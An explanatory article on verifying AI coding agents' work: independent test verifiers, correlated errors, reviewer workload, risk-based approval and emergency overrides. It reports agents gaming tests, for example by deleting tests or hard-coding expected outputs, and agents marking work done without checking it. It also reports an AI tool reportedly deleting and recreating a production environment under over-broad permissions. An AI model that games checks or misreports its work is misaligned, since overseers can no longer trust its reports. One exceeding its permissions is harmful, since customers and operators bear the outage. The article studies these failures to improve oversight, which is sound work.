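The agent building the software may try to pass the tests without doing the task. Suppose a test checks that a €40 basket costs €45 with delivery. The agent can make the test pass by correcting the calculation, by writing code that returns €45 whenever the goods cost €40, or by deleting the test. Sion and April cite two benchmarks that test for such shortcuts. In SpecBench, agents passed the tests they could see but failed hidden tests of the same requirements, and the gap between the two results was wider for larger programs. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written specification of what the software should do, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents cheated,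 for example by deleting tests.

An agent that writes both the code and the tests may also repeat the same misreading in both. If it wrongly believes that delivery is free above €30, it will program that rule and then write a test that expects free delivery on a €40 basket. The test will pass even though the rule is wrong.

Finally, the builder may understand the task but test only the cases it thought of. The agent might handle discount vouchers correctly but write no test that includes one. The current release would work, but if someone later broke the voucher calculation, every test would still pass.

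The pipeline can rerun the agent's tests on a clean machine, which guards against an agent misreporting its results but helps with none of these three problems. For those, the shop needs tests from a verifier, a separate person or program that works from the specification. The builder should not be able to read these tests, or it could tailor its code to them too.

### What a second check adds

A fault gets past both sets of tests only if the builder's tests miss it and the verifier's tests miss it as well:

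```
P(both miss) = P(builder misses)
               × P(verifier misses, given that the builder missed)
```

The verifier's ordinary miss rate is correct for the last term only if the two parties' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by the builder does not make a miss by the verifier more likely. The table shows a hypothetical case with 1,000 faults, in which the builder and the verifier each miss 10%.

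| Hypothetical numbers, per 1,000 faults | Errors are independent | Verifier misses half of what the builder missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the builder misses | 100 | 100 |
| Of those 100, faults the verifier also misses | 10 | 50 |
| Of the other 900, faults the verifier misses | 90 | 50 |
| Verifier's overall miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Faults that get past both | 1% | 5% |

The verifier has the same overall miss rate in both columns, but five times as many faults get through in the right-hand column. A team therefore can't tell how much a verifier will add by testing it on a general collection of faults. To find out, the team has to test it on faults that the builder missed.

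A verifier that misses more faults can still be the better choice if its misses are independent of the builder's. If the builder missed 10% of faults and the verifier missed 30%, only 3% would get past both.

### Programs that fail together

Doubts about whether errors are independent are much older than coding agents. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The technique works best when the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether they do.

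Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a program they trusted.

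Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification. Students from different universities still made the same mistakes, and even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had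 several faults in common with others.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had studied one small program and concluded only that the technique's reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

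In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, using the same specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weak points in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought that the shared faults they found involved no ambiguity in it. If Ron and colleagues are right, using a different author won't remove these errors, and somebody has to clarify the specification.

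Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for the majority of three programs. So a second or third check can be well worth having even when its errors overlap with those of the first.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, estimated how much overlapping failures reduce the benefit of voting among programs. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, in five languages. Voting among three or five programs gave only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Mixing models is therefore better than asking one model several times.

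Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, two closely related Llama models chose the same answer 97% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. As models improve, builders may therefore make fewer mistakes, while verifiers may become more likely to miss the ones that remain. The study used quiz questions rather than software tests, so its results are only a reason for caution.

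### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Standards for critical software distinguish several ways a verifier can be independent. The 2004 edition of IEEE standard 1012, on verification and validation, defines three (IEEE, 2005). A newer edition, published in August 2025, is now the active standard (IEEE, 2025). Sion and April adapt the three kinds to agents, replacing financial independence with what they call incentive independence.

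| Kind | For people, according to IEEE | For agents, according to Sion and April |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the software form their own understanding of the problem | The verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or working files, and may use another model |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when | The system that runs the builder does not start, configure or stop the verifier |
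| Financial, or incentive | A separate organisation controls the budget for verification | The verifier's objective does not depend on the builder's success |

IEEE values technical independence for its "fresh viewpoint", which helps people notice errors that the developers are too close to see. This independence helps prevent the tester from sharing the builder's misreading. For example, an agent that reads the builder's explanation before writing tests is likely to adopt the builder's mistaken idea that delivery is free above €30.

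Many coding agents can start a second agent to test their work. This common arrangement lacks managerial independence because the first agent writes the second agent's instructions and decides what to do with the results. The first agent could ask for tests of the basket only, or stop the second agent when it objects. This is true even if the second agent has a fresh context, meaning that it hasn't seen the first agent's conversation. The pipeline should start the verifier instead, with instructions that the builder cannot edit.

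Telling the verifier to "get this change ready for release", for example, removes its incentive independence, because it then succeeds only when the builder does. Financial independence in the older sense also matters for agents, because tests cost money to generate and run, and a development team that is late with a release could lower the verifier's spending limit.

The standard allows different degrees of independence. In classical verification, the most independent form, an outside organisation is independent in all three respects. IEEE says regulations generally require this where failure could cost lives or cause very large losses. NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification for certain projects, including human spaceflight and those costing over $1 billion, and bars any company associated with the developer from doing it. In internal verification, the developers' colleagues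 do the work and are less independent in all three respects. A verifier agent that the web shop runs for its own team would be internal at best, which seems proportionate for a delivery charge.

### A verifier with a fresh context

Sion and April tested whether a verifier finds more faults than the builder, and whether it matters which model the verifier uses. They registered their two main hypotheses before running the study.

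Sion and April used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. One handles documents and payments, another handles room bookings, and the third handles equipment loans. They wrote the documents service themselves, and AI models that played no other part in the comparison wrote the other two. Each service had a few visible tests, a larger set of hidden tests and a correct reference program. In total, there were 46 seeded faults, which are small deliberate errors that the visible tests miss and the hidden tests catch.

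The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. A verifier in a fresh context then wrote further tests. In the fullest version, the verifier first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code, and could not change them afterwards. It then read the code and added more tests. It also received altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so that it could strengthen the later tests.

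When a test failed on the builder's program, the builder learned which input caused the failure, what the program did and which requirement this broke. It did not receive the test itself, which makes it harder to write code just to pass the test. Sion and April ran the whole process five times for each service, 15 times in all. They counted a seeded fault as found if a valid test failed on the program containing it.

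| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Seeded faults found | Correct programs blocked, as first scored | Correct programs blocked, after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| A fresh verifier, same model | Specification only | 90.6% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| A fresh verifier, same model | Specification and code | 93.7% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
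| A fresh verifier, same model | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| A fresh verifier, another provider's model | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The fullest version of the verifier found 95.4% of the faults, against 85.1% for the builder's own tests. Most of the 46 faults were easy enough for both, and they did equally well on 34. The verifier did better on eleven and the builder on one, a split that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). The advantage came from two of the services. Detection rose from 84.7% to 100% on room booking and from 77.1% to 92.9% on documents, but did not differ on equipment loans.

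The builder's tests and the verifier differed mostly on faults in cases that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. In the documents service, for example, each payment request carries a key so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. The builder's program correctly tied this key to the customer. One seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. Another made a similar mistake with markers for pages of results. The builder's tests found neither fault in any of the five runs, while the verifier found them in six of ten attempts.

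Sion and April's counts also allow a rough check for correlated errors. With 46 faults and five runs, there were 230 chances to find a fault. The builder's tests missed 34 and the verifier's missed 10. If the errors had been independent, one or two of these misses would have coincided, but at least nine did. Five were a single fault in the loans service that both missed in every run, and four were the session faults that the verifier failed to find. The verifier missed about 4% of all faults but at least 26% of those the builder had missed. Together the two sets of tests missed about 4%, compared with the 0.6% expected if the errors had been independent. Adding the verifier was still a large improvement on the builder alone, but the shop would underestimate the combined miss rate if it multiplied the two separate rates.

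When the verifier was GPT-5.5, a model from a different provider than the builder's, detection was 85.1%, the same as for the builder's own tests. The verifier that shared the builder's model did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none. But this compares only one pair of models, so the result could reflect GPT-5.5's ability at the task rather than its different origin. GPT-5.5 may also have done less work, since it used about 70,000 tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) per run, compared with 126,000 for the other verifier.

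A different model should help most when the builder has misread the specification. That never happened in this study, where all 15 of the builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test. The study therefore doesn't contradict Nogueira and colleagues' finding that mixing models helps somewhat. For a team with a limited budget, a fresh context is the safer first step because it costs little and some evidence supports it.

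The verifier also found questions that the specification left unanswered, which the detection rates don't measure. When it worked from the specification alone, it reported at least one such question in 91% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The verifier that shared the builder's model raised the payment key question in most runs when it started without the code. The question never came up in the builder's own tests or in the reports of the verifier that had the code from the start. At the web shop, a similar question might be whether free delivery depends on the price before or after a voucher. Code always contains some answer to such a question, and a verifier that reads the code first may not notice that nobody chose that answer.

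No program was actually faulty, so Sion and April could measure detection only on planted faults and could not say how often a verifier would stop a bad release. They also saw no builder write code just to pass the tests or misread the task, so their evidence covers only incomplete testing. Three small services are very different from a company's whole system, and the advantage is based on a dozen faults. The direction of the result is plausible, but a team shouldn't expect the same ten-point improvement on its own software.

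### When the verifier is wrong

A gate that releases software only if all the verifier's tests pass can block correct software. In the initial scoring, the most complete verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. The study's own test harness, the program that runs the tests, caused much of this problem.

The verifier had written some tests as templates, meant to be run several times with different values. The harness ran them without supplying any values, so they crashed on every program, including the reference program. These tests made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They had excluded invalid tests from the detection figures, so if anything the defect made the verifiers look slightly worse at finding faults. But the gate treated each crash as a failed test.

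Sion and April discovered the defect only after the runs, but one builder had already diagnosed it. When the builder was told that its booking program had failed, it replied that the test functions had run without their arguments, and it left its code unchanged. A more compliant agent might have changed a correct program in response to the false failure report.

IEEE's standard calls for testing any tool that developers and verifiers share, because an error in the tool can hide errors in the software. In this case, the error hid correct work instead. A simple precaution is to run each new test on a program already known to be correct, if the team has one. Sion and April recommend that the harness reject any test it can't run instead of reporting a failure. A production gate should still block the release in that case and report that the check broke.

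Running the template tests properly reduced the number of blocked programs from 14 to 8. That is still more than half, even though only 0.7% of this verifier's tests were wrong about what the software should do. A strict gate is sensitive to rare errors because one wrong test is enough to block a release. If each of 100 tests had an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong test would be about 50% (1 − 0.993^100).

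Many of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification leaves open. Some required the service to accept passwords containing characters that the computer can't encode. The reference program happened to accept these passwords, so even running the tests against it didn't expose the problem. When Sion and April counted only the tests they had classed as valid, the gate still blocked two correct programs because of such passwords.

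When the builder disputes a test, it is better for the gate to hold the release and show a person the test, the requirement it cites and the builder's objection than to ignore the test, which would let the builder overrule its verifier. Sion and April's framework leaves that decision to a human. It also reports each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, rather than giving one overall score. They have not yet tested whether such a report helps people decide better.

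### Evidence must be newer than the change

Even good tests don't show that the final code works if they ran on an earlier version. If the agent corrects the delivery charge, sees the tests pass, and then tidies up one more line before handing the work back, the results apply only to the code before that last edit.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, looked at how often this happens in ordinary work. They analysed all 45 sessions of the VS Code Copilot agent stored on one author's computer, dating from April to October 2026. They divided these into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. They then used a set of rules to search each of these for a check after the last edit, such as a test, a build, a run of the changed program or a look at the page in a browser.

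The rules found no such check in 25.1% of the episodes. To see how reliable this was, one of the authors inspected random samples without seeing the overall results. Of 30 episodes labelled unverified, 25 really were, and of 30 labelled verified, one was not. Correcting for both kinds of error gives 23.4%, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%:

```
0.251 × 0.833  +  0.749 × 0.033  =  0.234
```

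In about a quarter of the episodes, the agent handed back code that it had not checked since its last edit. Of the 322 to-do items that it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

These figures come from one product and one developer, who worked mainly on tools for testing computer chips, so other teams could have quite different rates. The developer may also have tested some of the work by hand, which the transcripts would not show.

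Other features of the method make the results look better than they are. The rules detect only whether a check ran, so a failed test counts as verification. Khan and K S call these checks independent, meaning independent of the agent's claim to have finished, but the same agent usually ran them. Only 4.5% of the checking actions were formal tests, and most often the agent ran what it had changed. The remaining three quarters of episodes therefore had some recent check, but not necessarily one by anyone other than the builder.

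Khan and K S propose counting a task as verified only if a check passed, ran after the last edit and used the files the agent changed. The last condition matters because a test machine can still hold an old copy of the files when a new test starts. Their prototype identifies files by location, which would not reveal an old copy, and they plan to compare digests instead.

The web shop already records a digest for each package, so its gate can apply this rule without relying on clocks. The pipeline stores each test result with the tested package's digest and the settings version, and the gate accepts only results where both match the release. If the agent tidies up one more line, the new package has no test results, so both the builder's and the verifier's tests have to run again.

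## Human sign-off, AI reviewers and the limits of review capacity

When an agent edits one more line, the pipeline can rerun its tests in minutes, but a colleague may not have time to review the change again. A team can start ten more agents in a morning, but the number of people who understand its payment code stays about the same. If production release requires human approval, the team either releases only as much as its reviewers can read or pressures them to read faster.

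### A reviewer's queue

Suppose the developer's colleague at the web shop can review ten changes a day. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a change's arrival until she has finished with it:

```
average days per change = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)
```

| Changes arriving per day | Average time per change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
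| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10 or more | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

The reviewer spends a tenth of a day on each change, on average. When five changes arrive daily, a change waits about that long before she starts on it. When nine arrive, it waits nine times as long. The delay rises steeply because she can't use a quiet morning to review changes that haven't arrived yet, and at nine changes a day she has little spare time to catch up after a busy afternoon.

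The formula assumes that a single reviewer takes changes in the order they arrive, that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution). Real teams depart from all of these assumptions. If every review took exactly the same time, the average with nine arrivals would be 0.55 days instead of a full day. Agents' changes probably arrive in bursts, since a developer may start several agents around the same time, and bursts make the waits longer. Even so, extra work causes much more delay when a reviewer is busy 90% of the time than when they are busy half the time.

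If agents double the arrivals from five a day to ten, the reviewer reaches her limit. To keep the average turnaround at 0.2 days, she would need a capacity of fifteen a day, which means cutting the average review from 48 minutes to 32 in an eight-hour day. She may well do this without deciding to. People complain about a long queue, but the gate records the same approval whether she spent two minutes or 48 on a change.

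### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, first published in July 2026) examines a company where output doubled. The unnamed company sells customer support software to businesses. It has several hundred engineers and doesn't limit their use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, with logs of who used AI tools and when.

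Because developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The unadjusted average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

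For review, He and colleagues describe company-wide trends and don't estimate a causal effect. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that people commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

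These percentages can make it seem as if people stopped reviewing. The table applies them to a company that goes from 100 pull requests to 310, assuming that all the figures have roughly the same starting point.

| What people did with a pull request | Before, out of 100 | In April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
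| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

On these numbers, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, roughly in line with the increase in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many without commenting. Reviewers each seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and most of the additional changes did not get it.

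A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all. A production gate accepts the approval in either case. Toward the end of the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The company's queue behaved much as expected from the formula. He and colleagues measured the 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge, meaning that one in ten pull requests took longer. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company regained speed mostly by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful human review, which remained slower than before.

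Quality did not noticeably decline. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that they were no more likely to follow a merged AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and teams that insist on a person reading every change need to take it seriously. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss unnoticed defects, production incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. They would probably also miss fraud and stolen passwords, which are rare enough that a company could stop requiring a second person's review for a year and see no difference.

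The study covers one company, whose generous budgets and many new repositories make it an unusually favourable case. The complaint about reviewers' workload is more widespread. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* draws on 1,110 written survey answers from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. They write for DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme on how organisations deliver software, unrelated to the EU law of the same abbreviation. They explain that an author can now produce a very large change quickly, while the reviewer still has to check every line. Much of the time saved in writing therefore goes into checking, often by someone other than the author.

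### Amazon's outages and a disputed rule

Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after a service interruption that involved its own AI coding tool. The company and the press disagree about how much the tool contributed to the interruption, and about what Amazon required of its engineers after later outages.

The interruption happened in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let the Kiro tool make certain changes. The tool reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's account of the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.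 The Financial Times counted at least two outages of this kind.

Amazon rejected this in a February 2026 post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. The company blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In other statements reported by The Decoder, the company said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and that AI tools were involved in the December event only by coincidence.

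The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than their tone suggests. Someone's role had broader permissions than it should have, the tool acted with those permissions, and nobody else had to approve the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But a separate identity with fewer permissions would have limited what the tool could delete, and a second approver could have asked why deletion was necessary.

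Amazon says its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each change, or only an engineer's access to production. Under the second reading, an agent with approved access could still delete something that nobody had agreed to delete.

In March 2026, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The worst lasted six hours, during which shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, and Amazon attributed the outage at the time to "a software code deployment".

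The Financial Times then obtained a briefing for an internal meeting about the incidents. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the damage spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as already in force.

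In a second post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about recent Amazon.com service incidents and AI*, Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that AWS was not involved. Amazon does accept that its systems let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

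The evidence for the rule therefore consists of press accounts of internal messages, and it conflicts with a direct denial. Other reports describe a measure that Amazon's post doesn't address. Roytburg recounts that CNBC saw a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments.

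Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes would be hard to sustain, whether or not Amazon ever adopted it. If a senior engineer can review ten changes a day and works with five junior engineers who each produce two, reviewing leaves her no time for her own work. Restricting the rule to AI-assisted changes would not reduce her load much, because the company in He and colleagues' study had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by the end of the study. The rule could also miss incidents like the one Amazon describes, in which an AI tool gave advice but wrote no code.

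The reported 90-day programme avoids both problems. It selects changes by the system they affect, whoever or whatever wrote them.

### Sorting changes by risk

A team that can't review everything carefully can decide in advance which changes a person should review. DORA's guidance on change approval lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need their attention. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals only for chosen file paths is a simple way to separate changes.

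To keep the reviewer's queue short, automated checks must approve a large share of changes on their own. If agents have doubled the web shop's changes from five a day to ten, and automated checks alone approve 19% of them, 8.1 a day still reach the reviewer, and each takes about half a day to get through review. Returning to the old average of 0.2 days would mean approving half of all changes without her. Even that is optimistic, because the changes left for her are the difficult ones. If they slow her down to eight reviews a day, and five changes a day reach her, each will take a third of a day on average.

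The 19% figure comes second-hand from Clinton, who writes that Intercom, another software company, automatically approves that share of its pull requests. Clinton adds that Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. Without a comparison, it is impossible to know how much of the improvement came from automatic approval.

Clinton's company, Anthropic, divides its code by risk. It requires strict human approval for some entire codebases and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. For everything else it relies much more on automated review. When somebody opens a pull request, several agents examine it, each with a narrow task and access to information about past incidents. Conventional scanning programs also post their findings. Further tests check rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data, and can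 trigger additional human review.

Clinton argues that several narrow reviewers work better than one general reviewer because each can concentrate on its task and one may catch what another misses. However, reviewers that run on similar models may miss the same faults.

New AI reviewers start with a trial period. At first a person must approve their comments, and Anthropic's staff try to get malicious changes past them. Clinton doesn't specify how well a reviewer must do, or for how long, before the company trusts it. Planting faults is sensible because a reviewer that sees only correct code can look perfect by approving everything. A trial should also count false alarms, which were a problem for Sion and April's verifiers.

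After the trial, people check a sample of the automated approvals. Sampling is more likely to reveal a reviewer that is often wrong than one that is occasionally wrong. Suppose AI reviewers approve 1,000 changes in a month, five of them wrongly, and people check 50 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is about 77% (0.95^5). Anthropic weights its sample towards riskier changes, which makes finding bad approvals more likely if the company has judged the risks well. If the number of changes triples, checking 5% of them takes three times as much reading. And since people check after the approval, a bad change may already be in production when they find it.

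Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as Anthropic gained confidence in its AI reviewers by requiring them to prove that each finding was valid. He and colleagues found the opposite trend, but counted only human comments. Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

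Both figures come from the company, and Clinton doesn't define "substantive" or give the dates. A rise in comments shows that the reviewers raise more points, but not how many faults they still miss. The estimate about past incidents is more informative but fairly modest, since about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through. It might even be too high, because Anthropic's reviewers can draw on information about past incidents and, if they had it during this test, could have recognised bugs the company already knew about.

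Sorting also gives a lot of power to whoever assigns the risk ratings. Clinton describes a program that assesses the security of new projects from their design documents. Once Anthropic trusted the program's assessments, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch low-risk. In such a system the rating largely replaces the approval, and a team might, even unintentionally, get a lower rating by describing its project in reassuring terms.

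A safer basis is something the author can't easily alter, such as which system a change affects. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. One missing character caused the web shop's mistaken free-delivery threshold, while a new page of help text could hardly do as much damage, even though it may have hundreds of lines.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer look at. The monitoring is easy to neglect, and without it a team might exempt the help pages in January and the email templates in March, each for good reasons, and find by the end of the year that nobody understands a large part of its software.

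### The case against approval steps

Many engineers doubt that approval makes releases safer. Traditionally, a change advisory board, whose members may know little about the software, meets to approve proposed changes. DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps Report* found that approval by such a board or by a senior manager made software delivery worse. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

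Older surveys gave a similar result. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, in which Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed surveys from 2014 to 2017. Outside approval was correlated with slower and less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. More can go wrong in a large batch, and faults are harder to find. Teams that respond to a failure by adding another approval make the next batch even larger.

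These are correlations from surveys, so they can't establish causation. Some companies probably introduced a board because their releases kept failing, which would make boards look worse than they are. The surveys also measure failed changes, so they wouldn't count a fraud that a board prevented.

The objection is still persuasive against distant committees, but it is much weaker against peer review, the check that most production gates require. DORA recommends peer review as the way to separate duties, with the approval recorded in the team's development platform and automated tests to catch problems early. A colleague who works on the same code can read a small change the same day and is likely to understand it. A committee member who sees a list of forty changes can do little except ask whether the tests passed, which a program could check more reliably. Financial firms in the EU have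 less choice, since their regulation requires an independent function and a teammate may not qualify.

The surveys from 2014 to 2019 date from before coding agents, when a colleague could usually keep up with what her team wrote. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and concluded that AI mainly amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to Baolin and Harvey's summary, teams that use more AI tend to deliver more software but have less stable releases. A year earlier, DORA had found that AI also slowed delivery. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that the slowdown had gone by 2025 but the instability remained.

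This seems to conflict with the steady revert rate that He and colleagues found. Both findings can be right, since DORA asked people at many organisations about the reliability of their releases, while He and colleagues counted reversed changes at one well-funded company. In announcing the report, Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak controls, arguing that more changes lead to trouble where a team lacks strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. On that view, a team that removes approvals to gain speed needs good automated checks in place first.

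To reduce the load on reviewers, Baolin and Harvey suggest giving authors AI feedback as they write, so that fewer faults reach the reviewer, and having review agents enforce the organisation's standards before a person looks at the change. They also suggest dividing large AI-generated changes into small ones. The total number of lines to read stays the same, but small changes are easier to understand and don't hold up other work the way one enormous change does. Baolin and Harvey also question whether teams still need the usual kind of code review, in which a colleague looks at a change whenever she has time, and suggest that money spent on automated tests may bring a better return.

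Better tests could do much of a reviewer's work, particularly finding ordinary mistakes, but they can't replace her approval of the release. That approval protects against a dishonest colleague or a stolen password even when she misses a bug. A team might therefore leave most of the bug-finding to programs and ask reviewers only whether anybody wanted the change and whether it belongs where it was made, for example in the payment code. This takes less time than reading every line, though a well-disguised malicious change could still get past a reviewer who checks only its purpose.

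DORA advises teams to measure how long changes wait for approval, separately for each level of risk. The figures from He and colleagues' company are a reason to also record how many approvals include a comment. If the number of changes doubles while waiting times stay short and comments become rare, reviewers probably no longer have time to read the changes.

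## Emergency changes, rollback and gradual release

Waiting half a day for a reviewer does little harm when the change is a new help page, but a web shop loses orders every minute that a faulty release stops customers from paying. If the developer has a one-line repair and the colleague who could approve it is unavailable, releasing the repair can hardly make things worse. Even the EU's rules for financial firms, which require independent approval, allow that approval to come after an emergency change is released, provided the firm has safeguards in place at the time of the change.

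Going back to the version that worked is often better than releasing the repair without the production checks.

### Google's emergency override

Google's check on production jobs normally blocks any job built from unreviewed code. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by adding a flag to the request to start the job. Google explains that restoring a broken service comes first and may require unreviewed code. The override also helps if the check itself breaks and blocks releases, and any other gate that blocks releases when it breaks needs something similar.

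The engineer must submit a justification with the request. Google logs the justification, the job details and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. The snapshot lets someone read exactly what ran, even if the engineer never adds a hurried repair to the main code.

Google also notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service. The owners are likely to know whether there really was an outage, so they can help detect a thief using an engineer's password. The security team acts as a check on the owners. Google's daily comparison of running jobs with their policies then detects the unreviewed job, which reminds the owners to replace it.

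These measures mostly reveal misuse rather than prevent it, and an alert can't recover data that a thief has already copied. Honest engineers also make mistakes under pressure. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a Google book, reports that a meaningful fraction of Google's outages from 2015 to 2018, though not most, came from someone acting alone without a safety check. An override permits that kind of action, so Google treats it as a last resort.

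### Keeping the override rare

*Google系统架构解密* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), the Chinese edition of the same book, recommends that every emergency deployment raise an alarm and get a prompt audit, because attackers may abuse the mechanism. It adds that these deployments must be rare for the audits to be practical. If the web shop's engineers use the override twice a month, somebody can ask about each case, but if they use it twenty times a day, a thief's release will be hard to tell from the others.

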